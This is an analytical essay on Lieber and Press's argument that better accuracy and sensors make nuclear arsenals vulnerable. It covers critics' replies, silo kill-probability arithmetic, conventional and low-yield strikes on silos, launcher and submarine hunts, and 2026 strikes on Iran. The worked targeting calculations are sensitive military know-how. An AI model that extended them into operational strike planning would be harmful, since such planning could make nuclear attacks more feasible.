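# Daryl Press on counterforce, sensing technology and the stability of nuclear deterrence

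## Daryl Press and the claim that secure nuclear arsenals can become vulnerable

Daryl Press is a political scientist at Dartmouth College who studies nuclear deterrence, US security policy and the effects of new technology on war. Since 2006 he and Keir Lieber, a political scientist at Georgetown University, have argued that nuclear arsenals are easier to destroy than scholars and officials tend to assume, and that better weapons and sensors keep making them more vulnerable. Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat to strike back after an attack. If Lieber and Press are right, some countries that now rely on that threat may be unable to carry it out.

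Press earned his first degree at the University of Chicago and his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He is a professor of government at Dartmouth, whose faculty page, *Daryl Press*, lists him as the first faculty director of the college's Davidson Institute for Global Security. He co-founded the Strategic Forces Boot Camp, an annual programme on analysing nuclear forces, in partnership with Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. He also consults regularly for the US Defense Department and is a non-resident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. His first book, *Calculating Credibility* (2005), is about how leaders assess military threats. His second, written with Lieber, is *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020).

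### How a nuclear force survives an attack

A nuclear power can aim its weapons at an enemy's cities, or at the enemy's nuclear weapons and the command system that controls them. Strategists call the second option counterforce. Its most ambitious form is the disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy the whole enemy nuclear force before the enemy can retaliate. Such a strike has to be nearly perfect, because one that destroyed 180 of 200 missiles would still leave 20, which could devastate the attacker's largest cities.

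Survivability is the ability of a force to withstand a first strike and still retaliate. In *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), a short version of their argument for physicists, Lieber and Press describe hardening, concealment and redundancy as the three ways to achieve it. Hardening means putting missiles in reinforced silos, aircraft in strengthened shelters and command posts underground. Concealment means hiding and moving forces. Submarines hide in the ocean, and mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire missiles, scatter over large areas of countryside. Aircraft are harder to hide because they need runways, but they can disperse to other airfields or stay in the air during an alert. Redundancy means having several types of weapon, many bases and duplicate communication networks, so that no single flaw or lucky hit disables the force.

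The first two methods are hard to combine. A silo needs heavy construction that is hard to hide, and it cannot move once an enemy has found it. A mobile launcher can drive away, but it has little protection if the enemy learns where it is. Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*, a review of the authors' main article, that mobile launchers and submarines have always been fairly easy to destroy, but that locating all of them was hard.

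Each method therefore has its own weakness, and Lieber and Press think all three are now less reliable. Accurate warheads threaten whatever cannot move, and improved sensors threaten whatever depends on not being seen. Redundancy has shrunk because Russia and the United States cut their arsenals after the Cold War. Lieber and Press say little about redundancy, and Ludvik notes that they mostly just refer to the well-known reductions. Yet a government can restore redundancy more directly than the other two by spending money, which matters when judging whose arsenal is in danger.

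### From "nuclear primacy" to a theory of rivalry

The argument began as a claim about the United States' nuclear advantage in 2006. Mutual assured destruction (MAD), which Lieber and Press usually call stalemate, is the condition in which neither side can escape devastating retaliation. In *The End of MAD?* (2006) they pointed out that the US arsenal had steadily improved while Russia's had decayed and China's had modernised very slowly. They concluded that the United States stood "on the verge of attaining nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and China in a first strike. They supported this with a simple exchange model, which calculates how many weapons would survive such an attack.

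Such a claim dates quickly, since Russia could rebuild and China could speed up. In a later essay for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Lieber and Press put more weight on technology. They granted that the usual association of nuclear weapons with stalemate and slaughter was correct for the later decades of the Cold War. But they argued that weapons had since become accurate enough for some nuclear strikes to produce almost no radioactive fallout and so kill far fewer people.

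"The New Era of Counterforce", published in the journal *International Security* in 2017, made the technological case in full and applied it to arsenals around the world. The international security section of the American Political Science Association named it best article the following year. The authors condensed it for policymakers in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a brief the journal published that May. They write that pinpoint accuracy and better sensors are negating hardening and concealment, but that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

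The book grew out of this work, and its central chapter is a revised version of the 2017 article. In their *Acknowledgments*, Lieber and Press recall a day-long workshop at the University of Chicago where colleagues criticized the manuscript in detail. Lieber and Press had framed it far more narrowly, but the colleagues persuaded them that it was a critique of the theory of the nuclear revolution, perhaps the dominant account of how nuclear weapons affect international politics. The idea was not wholly new to them, since Lieber had already linked vulnerable arsenals to continued rivalry between nuclear powers in the abstract of a 2017 talk on the new era of counterforce. Still, the technical claim came before the general theory, and either could be wrong without the other. Arsenals might well be growing more vulnerable, for example, even if that vulnerability explains little about why states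 compete.

### The theory of the nuclear revolution and its puzzle

The theory took shape late in the Cold War, in the work of Robert Jervis, Kenneth Waltz, Charles Glaser and others. Avey (2023) sets out its logic in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on Lieber and Press's book and three others. Wars before 1945 could be ruinous, but mostly for the loser, so a leader who expected to win might reasonably fight. When both sides can retaliate after absorbing a first strike, winning on the battlefield no longer protects either of them. Nuclear weapons create this condition because they are small, immensely destructive and easy to deliver. The theory also holds that once two states have reached this condition, neither can realistically escape it.

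If this is right, major wars between nuclear powers should not occur, and their arms races should end, because a larger arsenal would not bring victory. Allies and strategic territory should lose much of their value, because neither would change the outcome of a nuclear war. Governments should worry less about a rival that gains slightly more from a trade deal or grows slightly faster. Crises should become rare, because the state defending the status quo usually cares more about the outcome, and its challenger should know that.

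The prediction about war has held up well, and Lieber and Press agree that nuclear weapons have helped prevent war between great powers. The other predictions have done badly. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building new weapons long after each could destroy the other, and they kept recruiting allies and contesting territory. Lieber and Press call this the central puzzle of the nuclear age. Some defenders of the theory had blamed this behavior on military bureaucracies or muddled thinking, and had treated the theory as advice that governments were foolish to ignore.

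### Why stalemate may not last

Lieber and Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that governments had good reasons to compete, because stalemate is hard to reach and can be lost.

They discuss the difficulty of reaching it by asking how large and how safe an arsenal must be to deter, and they compare four views, from least to most demanding. The first holds that simply having a few bombs is enough. The second requires weapons that could plausibly reach the enemy after an attack. The third requires near-certain retaliation, even if only against a handful of cities. The fourth requires retaliation that is both certain and massive. They then look at how US war planning changed as the Soviet force passed through these stages between 1950 and the mid-1960s.

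They found that a small, exposed Soviet arsenal made Washington more careful in peacetime. It also gave American planners a reason to prepare an overwhelming first strike in case war looked imminent, because the Soviet weapons were a serious threat that could still be destroyed. The arsenal therefore made the Soviet Union safer from attack in peacetime but exposed it to far greater destruction if war came. Only a force that could survive any conceivable disarming strike removes the incentive to prepare one, and building such a force takes years of the kind of competition that the theory expects to disappear.

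The authors hold that nuclear stalemate can be lost, and that the survivability of arsenals has risen and fallen over time, even for the superpowers. The United States kept looking for a way out of it after the Soviet Union had a secure force in the 1960s. It put great effort into finding and targeting Soviet weapons, including submarines, and succeeded more than most analysts realised. A state that fears such efforts has to keep improving its own forces, however safe they look today.

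The argument also concerns conventional war. A threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons is hard to believe if the invader can reply in kind. Countries that depend on such threats to protect themselves or their allies will want flexible forces that could carry out limited strikes, which go well beyond a simple ability to retaliate. This part of the argument would hold even if no arsenal could ever be destroyed, so it explains some rivalry without relying on accuracy or sensors.

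In their 2018 summary, Lieber and Press write that countries with considerable resources can keep their nuclear forces safe, at considerable cost and effort, while countries facing wealthy and technologically advanced rivals will find it increasingly difficult. This is a much narrower position than they took in 2006, when Russia's force was among those in doubt. The gap between strong and weak nuclear powers widens, but stalemate among the strongest can hold as long as they keep paying to protect their forces.

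### What reviewers of the book dispute

In the most damaging review, *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, Craig and Amadae (2021) accept the technological claims for the sake of argument, conceding that the United States may be close to being able to win a nuclear war. They attack the inference from behaviour to motive. Lieber and Press find it implausible that leaders could have misread the nuclear age for seventy-five years. Craig and Amadae reply that governments do persist in mistakes. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years and treated the survival of South Vietnam as a vital interest for about twenty. Officials defended both policies as strategy, but later opinion mostly judged them errors. Craig and Amadae write that treating long-lasting behaviour as proof of strategic reasoning "runs the risk of tautology".

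Craig and Amadae add that war planners did not decide whether to fight. In the Berlin and Cuban crises, American presidents made major concessions to avoid war despite massive nuclear superiority. Craig and Amadae also object that Lieber and Press rule out by assertion explanations such as the arms industry or bureaucratic interest driving the competition. They do not claim that these explanations are correct, which they consider very hard to prove.

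Lieber and Press partly answer this in the book, where their argument rests on more than the length of the rivalry. They also argue that American officials had accurate intelligence about Soviet forces, that war plans changed as those forces became harder to destroy, and that some of the effort to track them worked. Each of these claims could turn out false, so the argument is not circular. But showing that a policy could have served a strategic purpose does not show that leaders chose it for that purpose.

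The gap is widest for the late 1970s. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which moved US planning towards fighting a nuclear war rather than only deterring one. Craig and Amadae attribute the shift to political factors rather than any new Soviet weapon, and they fault the book for leaving the episode out. Brendan Rittenhouse Green's book on the same period draws on declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations and gives a fuller picture of what officials were thinking. His explanation includes domestic politics as well as technology.

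Craig and Amadae also see a contradiction in describing 1965 to 1990 as an era of MAD while the United States was trying to gain the upper hand. This criticism is weaker because it confuses a condition with a policy. Two countries can each be able to destroy the other even while one of them works hard to change that, and this is roughly what Lieber and Press say happened.

The charge that counterforce is a choice is harder to dismiss. Lieber and Press predict that China will build a more secure force and that the United States will develop the means to threaten it. Craig and Amadae call this "prescription masquerading as description", since only the United States could mount such an effort and Lieber and Press have long taken part in the American debate about whether it should. Lieber and Press reply in the *International Security* brief that counterforce relies on the same sensors and precise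 weapons as conventional war, so the capability will grow whatever Washington decides about its nuclear forces. This explains why the capability grows, but it doesn't determine how many warheads to aim at silos or whether to plan for a disarming strike at all. Lieber and Press themselves call for a new debate on the wisdom of such systems.

China's build-up since then does not show which side is right. Lieber and Press had forecast growth of this kind, and so had Craig and Amadae, who said China would respond if American forces threatened its ability to retaliate. In the 2023 paper *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press expected China to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to about 700 within a few years, and cited a Defense Department projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

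Avey questions how far the theory reaches. He argues that nuclear states face unequal pressure to compete, and that rivalry should be milder where the pressure is modest. Lieber and Press can accept this, since they themselves distinguish between rich states and weak ones. Avey also asks why anyone should trust the theory of the nuclear revolution when it predicts that nuclear powers will avoid war, if it is wrong about arms races, alliances and territory and if one side might escape stalemate. His own explanation for peace is that alerts, accidents and misread signals multiply as war approaches, and leaders draw back because they fear losing control of events. Lieber and Press doubt that this fear restrains leaders very much, because states without nuclear weapons have attacked states that have them. Avey considers those cases a poor guide, since a government facing an enemy without nuclear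 weapons has little reason to rush its own onto alert.

The historical record is reassuring for the weak states that Lieber and Press worry about most. Ludvik observes that the survival of small arsenals was always uncertain and that stronger enemies did consider attacking them, yet no crisis ended in a disarming strike. He mainly credits conventional deterrence, but also alliances, norms and geography. Lieber and Press, however, see the danger in a conventional war already under way, in which the weaker side threatens to use its nuclear weapons. There are very few cases to test this against. The Correlates of War project, a standard dataset, lists only one war between two nuclear-armed states up to 2007, the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, and India deliberately kept it from spreading.

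## Calculated strikes on missile silos and a modelled search of North Korea's roads

A missile silo is a vertical shaft of concrete and steel with an armoured door at ground level. Its position is known, so the result of an attack depends mainly on how close a warhead lands and how powerful it is. Silos are therefore the easiest part of Lieber and Press's argument to check with arithmetic.

### The chance of destroying one silo

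The calculation needs two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which an explosion would still destroy the silo. It grows with the warhead's yield, meaning its explosive power, and is smaller for harder silos. The circular error probable (CEP) describes accuracy: half of the warheads land within this distance of the aim point. If the misses scatter around the aim point in a bell curve, one warhead's chance of destroying the silo is

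P = 1 − 0.5^x, where x = (LR ÷ CEP)²

When the CEP equals the lethal radius, the chance is 50%. It rises to 94% if the CEP is half the lethal radius and falls to 16% if the CEP is twice the lethal radius. Yield matters less than accuracy because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of yield. Halving the CEP helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

In their International Security brief, Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. They credit better missile guidance and more exact knowledge of the submarine's position. Snyder (2024) offers a way to check this estimate in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*. He estimates that the hardest Russian silos can withstand about 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi) of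 blast pressure and American ones 2,000. He calculates that a 90-kiloton warhead on a Trident submarine missile, with a CEP of 90 metres, has an 89% chance of destroying a 1,500-psi silo. The same formula would give that warhead about an 8% chance with a CEP of 450 metres, so a fivefold gain in accuracy would be enough to explain the change.

Some of the gain may have come from a new fuze instead. Postol (2017) describes how it detonates a warhead above the target if the warhead would otherwise land too far past it. This raises the chance of destroying the target without making the missile more accurate. Postol estimates that a decade earlier only about 20% of US submarine warheads could destroy hardened targets.

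The news service Inside Science, reporting on the article before publication, put the modern figure at 80% rather than 90%. The difference probably comes from a different allowance for missiles that malfunction. According to Ludvik, in the article's calculations nearly all the submarine warheads of 1985 miss their silos and none of the modern ones do, though some modern ones still fail. If so, the modern figure is mostly an estimate of reliability, with 80% meaning one failure in five and 90% meaning one in ten.

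The formula is crude because it counts every explosion inside the lethal radius as fatal to the silo and every one outside it as harmless. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has a method that accounts for variation in soil and groundwater, and for the greater damage a long blast does than a short one at the same pressure. Snyder reports that researchers who compared the two methods found either little difference or slightly more surviving silos with the agency's method. Lieber and Press (2016) report in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that their core results held when they reran their own strike models with the Defense Department's damage-assessment system.

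I would worry more about the inputs, which outsiders have to estimate.

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 SALT I arms agreement, used the same formulas in 1976 to warn that a Soviet first strike could destroy America's land-based missiles. Snyder recounts that critics quickly found Nitze had left out important factors, and that later research showed Americans had exaggerated what Soviet missiles could do. Two of those critics, John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin, listed the breakthroughs such a strike would need. In a 2018 reply to letters in *Physics and Society*, Lieber and Press claim that all of these breakthroughs have since happened.

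### Two hundred silos

Lieber and Press use 200 silos as their example of a large arsenal. The table shows how many would survive on average if each warhead succeeded or failed independently of the others.

| Chance per warhead | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two each | Chance that none survives two each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9% | 182 | 166 | practically zero |
| 80% | 40 | 8 | 0.03% |
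| 90% | 20 | 2 | 13% |

The attack is hopeless with the warheads of 1985. With those of 2017, two warheads per silo destroy 99% of the silos, but the attacker has only about a 13% chance of destroying all 200 (0.99^200). A third warhead per silo would raise that chance to 82%, but the attack would then take 600 warheads. With two warheads per silo, an average of two missiles survive if each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its silo, and eight survive if that chance is 80%.

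One surviving missile can destroy a city, and some missiles carry several warheads. For a leader at peace, an 87% chance of losing at least one city is a very good reason not to attack. A leader convinced that the enemy is about to launch all 200 missiles faces a different choice, because two would do far less damage than 200. Lieber and Press have this situation in mind when they argue that counterforce could protect the United States if deterrence had already failed.

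The formula assumes that warheads fail independently of one another, which favours the attacker. If the silos are harder than the attacker believes, the second warhead will tend to fail wherever the first one did, and more than two silos will survive on average. A constant error in guidance would have the same effect. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of US and Soviet forces, lists this kind of bias among the constraints on counterforce, along with unreliable missiles and the possibility that the victim launches on warning. The formula does not account for launch on warning, which could leave the silos empty before the attacker's warheads arrive. However, a country that plans to fire within minutes of an alarm risks firing in response to a false one.

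### Fratricide and fallout

During the Cold War, aiming a second warhead at the same silo often added little. If the first missed, it still exploded nearby, and its blast or dust could destroy or deflect the second. Lieber and Press argue that greater accuracy has essentially eliminated this problem, known as fratricide, because the first warhead now either destroys the silo, which makes the second unnecessary, or breaks down in flight and raises no dust to block the second.

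This works only if warheads that fail to destroy the silo also fail to explode. That assumption looks right for the larger, 455-kiloton Trident warhead, which Snyder rates as almost certain to destroy a 1,500-psi silo if it functions. But he gives the 90-kiloton warhead an 89% chance, so about one in nine would explode too far away to destroy the silo and could still interfere with a second warhead. It is also unclear how much accuracy helps with dust from a successful hit on a neighbouring silo.

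Accuracy also permits smaller explosions. Fallout comes mainly from bursts low enough for the fireball to draw up soil, which later comes down radioactive. A planner with an accurate missile can use a low-yield warhead and set it to explode high enough to lift little soil but close enough to destroy the silo. Lieber and Press base their claim about low-fallout strikes on this method.

This requires considerable accuracy. The smallest setting on the American B61 bomb is about 0.3 kilotons. Scaling Snyder's figures for the 90-kiloton Trident warhead by the cube-root rule gives a lethal radius of roughly 24 metres against a 1,500-psi silo. For a 90% chance of destroying the silo, the bomb would need a CEP of about 13 metres, and probably a smaller one because a small explosion produces a shorter blast. A planner who uses better accuracy to reduce the yield cannot also use it to make the kill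 more certain, and the example of the 200 silos allows very little loss of certainty. Low fallout would also not protect people close to the targets, which matters if a command post is in a capital city.

### Conventional weapons against silos

In 2016 Lieber and Press still saw a sizable gap between nuclear and conventional weapons. The most powerful American conventional bomb has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, and the smallest nuclear one about 300 tons. The nuclear bomb's destructive radius is therefore roughly 4.5 times as large. They wrote that a conventional weapon had to hit a hardened target directly, and that jamming, air defences or even bad weather could make it miss.

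Snyder's calculations challenge the claim about direct hits. The weakest part of a silo is the missile inside, which hangs in a shock-absorbing system with a limited gap around it. When a nuclear blast wave passes over the ground, the silo moves sideways and the missile can strike the wall, even though the concrete holds. A conventional warhead that burrows into the soil and explodes much closer to the silo can shake it in a similar way.

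Because the details of the shock absorbers are secret, Snyder works from the hardness of the silo instead of calculating the force that would break the missile. He estimates how strongly a nuclear blast of that pressure would shake the ground along the shaft, then finds how near a buried conventional charge would have to be to produce the same average shaking. A Tomahawk cruise missile exploding 23 feet (7 metres) down would have to be within 19.5 feet (about 6 metres) of the wall of a 1,500-psi silo. A hit would therefore be lethal across an area about eight times that of the silo's cover.

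Snyder calculates that a Tomahawk with a CEP of 3 metres has a 99.8% chance of destroying a Russian or Chinese silo. The JASSM, a smaller missile launched from aircraft, has a 92% chance. The figures fall to 98% and 74% against the harder American silos. When Snyder set every input to its least favourable plausible value, including a CEP of 4 metres, the chances against a Russian or Chinese silo fell to 80% for the Tomahawk and 59% for the JASSM. Accuracy made the most difference. He wants a more detailed engineering simulation to confirm that a silo responds as he expects to the shorter shock from a conventional explosion.

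These percentages apply only to missiles that arrive and work. If all 200 Tomahawks did so, less than one of 200 silos would survive on average, but if air defences and malfunctions stopped one missile in ten, about 20 silos would survive. Flight time is another difficulty, since a Tomahawk flies below the speed of sound and would need over an hour to cover its full range of 1,600 kilometres. Snyder notes that radars may not reliably detect such missiles, but that an attack large enough to threaten a whole silo force would be much harder to hide.

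Snyder appears to be the same researcher who, with Benoît Pelopidas, criticised Lieber and Press in *New Era or New Error?* (2019). That letter was about American submarines, so it does not conflict with Snyder's work on silos, but a critic has apparently supplied some of the best support for Lieber and Press's case on silos. Other work also supports that case. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* (2022) identified the growing threat from precise conventional weapons as one of the main issues for American silos. Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, found that US hypersonic weapons, which would arrive much sooner than cruise missiles, could be as effective as nuclear missiles against silos if they are as accurate as their designers intend.

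### How much depends on silos

In a 2018 letter, Carr and MacDonald, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepted the technical point but thought it had little strategic importance. Only the United States and Russia then kept a significant share of their nuclear weapons in silos, and both had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. That was one reason they also had submarines, bombers and mobile launchers.

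Lieber and Press replied that an attacker would also target the hardened shelters, bunkers and command posts on which many nuclear states rely. This is a good answer for a surprise attack, but a weaker one for the case that worries Lieber and Press most, a conventional war already under way, because by then a sensible government would have moved its launchers and aircraft out of their shelters. Bunkers and command posts would remain, but destroying a command post does not destroy the weapons it controls, and officers elsewhere may have authority to fire them.

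China has since weakened Carr and MacDonald's objection by building large new silo fields. A simulation in *Is the Hunt Back On?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that none of China's current silos would survive an accurate American nuclear strike. Even if China filled the new fields with armed missiles over the next decade, only two or three missiles would be likely to survive, about as many as in the 200-silo example. The simulation takes its accuracy and hardness figures from earlier studies, so it extends their results to China without independently confirming them.

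### Watching North Korea's roads

Accurate weapons don't help an attacker who can't find the launcher. Lieber and Press estimated how much of North Korea's road network sensors could cover, using a geospatial model that combines maps with the sensors' positions and capabilities. Ludvik calls the analysis impressive but thinks it can lead readers to overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. He points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press concede that the result does not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

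The concession limits the result to the kind of state they consider most exposed. North Korea is small and has coasts on two sides, so aircraft can observe much of it from outside its borders. Russia and China can send launchers thousands of kilometres inland, where an enemy would have to rely on satellites or fly through strong air defences.

Even in North Korea, an attacker needs more than sensor coverage of the roads to destroy a launcher. The launcher has to be on the road when the sensor looks, and its crew can wait in a tunnel or time its moves to avoid passing satellites. Analysts or software then have to tell it apart from ordinary trucks and decoys. The attacker has to keep track of it until a weapon arrives, and the weapon has to hit. If, for illustration, each of these four steps succeeded 95% of the time, the attacker would destroy about 81% of the launchers. Out of 30, between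 five and six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.2%.

Nuclear weapons make the last step easier, since launchers are much softer than silos and a nuclear blast covers a wide area. Lieber and Press suggest that a low-yield airburst could make up for some uncertainty about where a launcher has gone, again with little fallout. But a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be almost 7 kilometres away ten minutes after the last sighting, well beyond the reach of a low-yield weapon aimed at its old position. The attacker would need to watch each launcher almost continuously or strike within a minute or two of the last sighting, and would need to hit all of them at about the same time, before the remaining crews learned of the attack and fired.

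## What real hunts for submarines and mobile missiles show

Armed forces have hunted mobile missile launchers in several wars, and the best-known attempt failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers but could not confirm that it had destroyed any mobile ones. Analysts have since cited the Scud hunt as evidence that mobile nuclear missiles are safe from a disarming strike.

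In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) say they think the comparison is misleading. American planners had barely studied the Scud force and did not know its launch sites or hiding places when the war began. Iraqi crews got their orders by landline or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept. Pilots took limited risks, since Scuds were inaccurate and could not reach the United States. A launcher for an intercontinental missile is also harder to hide. The Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, over twice as much as a Scud, and could use only certain roads. An attacker with nuclear missiles also would not need to know a launcher's position as exactly as a pilot with a conventional bomb does.

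Most of this is persuasive, but a nuclear state could use landlines and couriers too. Long and Green answer that its forces would then be slow to respond, and that an attack on the leadership or the lines might leave crews without orders. Letting crews fire on their own authority would solve that problem, but governments dislike doing so.

They also mention a more successful hunt. On the first day of the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel's air force destroyed most, but not all, of Hezbollah's longest-range rockets. That opening attack, presumably based on intelligence gathered in advance, resembles a disarming strike more than weeks of patrolling over a desert do.

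In the 1980s the United States prepared for a much harder hunt, for Soviet mobile missiles. A 1985 presidential directive called for an urgent programme against them. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force, so even at the higher figure a quarter of the missiles could have survived. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their crews might talk to one another by radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but if analysts could decode a crew's report of its position, they might match it to a launch site they had already mapped. How well this worked is still secret, because censors blacked out the two pages about it in the NSA history.

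### Better sensors and the cost of hiding from them

Lieber and Press argue that sensing has changed in five ways since the Scud hunt. Drones and unattended ground sensors now supplement satellites and manned aircraft. Together they collect more kinds of signal, including radar images, ground vibrations and vapours leaking from buildings. They can also watch a place persistently, produce sharper images and get data to commanders faster. In their *International Security* brief, Lieber and Press contrast these tools with the enormous difficulty the coalition had in 1991.

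Persistent surveillance probably matters most for launchers, because months of watching can reveal their usual routes, halts and hiding places, while a single photograph shows only where a launcher was. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, writes that the United States hunts by combining such peacetime study with groups of sensors at important locations and practice in following forces on patrol. He complains that sceptics judge each new sensor inadequate on its own, when the hunter would use it with many others.

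Carr and MacDonald objected in their 2018 letter that the list contains only gains for the side that searches. The side that hides may also find better ways to jam networked sensors, attack satellites or vary the vehicles that carry its weapons. Without a comparison of the two sides, Carr and MacDonald saw no reason to believe that the searchers would gain the advantage.

Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, especially for rich countries, but the hunter is usually richer in the cases that worry them. They added that launcher crews once had little to fear deep inside their own territory but must now time their moves to avoid radar satellites, deal with ground sensors, and anticipate every other means of detection.

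Each way of hiding also has drawbacks. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long described several in a letter answering Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, who had argued that China could defeat American surveillance. Mountain valleys can block a radar's view, but Green and Long (2017) point out that they have few roads, many of them steep, and that a heavy launcher climbs slowly. Tunnels hide launchers, but an attacker can aim at the entrances. A convoy finds it harder to keep radio silence when it has to arrange fuel, halts and rest for its crews. Decoys might fool one sensor, but another that measures many wavelengths of light could tell them from real launchers.

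Green and Long accuse Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move", meaning that they stop once they have found a countermeasure, without considering how it could be countered in turn. The charge also applies to Green and Long's own answers. They find the threat of jamming or attacking radar satellites the most convincing countermeasure, and reply that jammers would become targets and would show where to look. They also concede that it is hard to say, without more detailed analysis, who would win a long contest. Carr and MacDonald had asked for similar analysis.

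That analysis may be impossible in public. Press thinks only a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the balance precisely, though he considers its direction clear. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, also expects combining sensors to greatly improve tracking, but notes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles. Practice tracking the few launchers on peacetime patrol may therefore be a poor guide to tracking a whole force at once.

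### Iranian launchers in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and destroying its ballistic missile programme was one of their leading aims. The main campaign ended with a ceasefire on 8 April, according to The New Arab's *Battered but not broken* (2026). The campaign was a far larger test of launcher hunting than the 1991 Gulf War, and it came after 35 years of improvements in sensors.

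The strikes on Iran's missile launchers looked effective at first, but progress then slowed. On 11 March, The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026) reported an Israeli estimate that about 160 of some 500 mobile and fixed launchers still worked. Israel believed that the strikes had destroyed about a third and disabled another third. Two days later, The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a week of intensive strikes had left the number largely unchanged, even though 80% of Iran's air defences were gone. In a CNN report on the website of the American television station KQ2, two sources said that Iranian crews had managed to fire and then move, which made the launchers difficult to track.

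In early April, the United States estimated that about 50% of Iran's missile launchers were intact, while Israel estimated that 20 to 25% were operational, according to Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026). Israel excluded launchers in tunnels it had attacked, while the United States included launchers that the strikes had buried but not destroyed.

Iran got many of those launchers back. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, described classified assessments from early May that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and had regained access to roughly 90% of its underground missile sites. American commanders had been short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so they had often sealed tunnel entrances instead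 of trying to destroy everything inside.

There is no precise public count of Iran's losses, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, acknowledges in an article that stresses the damage to Iran's missile factories (FDD 2026). But the March and May figures are fairly consistent. If the strikes permanently destroyed about a third of the launchers, and Iran dug out or repaired most of the others, it would have roughly two-thirds left. On Israel's pre-war count of 500, which includes fixed launchers, that means about 150 to 170 destroyed in 40 days and well over 300 surviving. The true losses could be higher if Iran replaced some launchers.

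The campaign did much better at stopping launches. Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*, quote a Pentagon official's estimate that missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90% since the war began. The drop does not show how many launchers could still fire, because some crews may have been trapped underground and others waiting. Iran could still attack in June, when AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left* reported that Kuwait had intercepted 30 ballistic missiles that week.

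A 90% drop in attacks is a large success in a conventional war, but it falls far short of a disarming strike. The attackers also had advantages they might lack against a nuclear state, including control of the air and weeks to search. Iranian crews gave away their positions whenever they fired, while nuclear crews would stay hidden until ordered to retaliate. It would be reckless to assume from this record that conventional strikes could disarm a nuclear state that had a similar force.

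A sudden nuclear strike would have other advantages. It could hit launchers in their garrisons before they dispersed and collapse tunnels that conventional bombs only blocked. Blocking the tunnels might be enough if more weapons arrived before the crews could dig out. The United States would also be less likely to save its best weapons for another war if it faced nuclear missiles. Iran is also about 14 times the size of North Korea, whose roads Lieber and Press modelled.

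The uncertainty about numbers applies to both kinds of attack. DW reported that Israel had put Iran's pre-war stock at about 2,500 missiles and that some independent experts had put it as high as 6,000. *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*, published by The Jerusalem Post in November, gave the American estimate of what remained as 1,500 to 2,500. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said in the same article that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". Nuclear arsenals are smaller and usually get closer attention, so the error may also be smaller, but an attacker would need to be nearly certain of the total before striking.

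### Trailing Soviet missile submarines

The historical evidence that hunts can succeed is much stronger for submarines than for mobile missile launchers. Early Soviet ballistic missile submarines were noisy, and their missiles' short range meant they had to enter the Atlantic to threaten the United States. To get there from their northern bases, they passed between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, where the US Navy and its allies could wait for them.

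The Navy relied on passive acoustics, listening for the noise a submarine makes. Its main network, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), consisted of underwater microphones that took advantage of how sound travels in the deep ocean. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer in between, so noise that enters it can travel hundreds of miles with little loss.

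SOSUS could not fix a Soviet submarine's position exactly, but the US Navy could use it to decide where a quiet American attack submarine should wait. According to Long and Green, that submarine could then follow the Soviet boat, sometimes for its entire patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the boat again. American submarines followed so closely that at least three collided with their targets in 1970. The United States also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables, which would have revealed patrol times and tactics.

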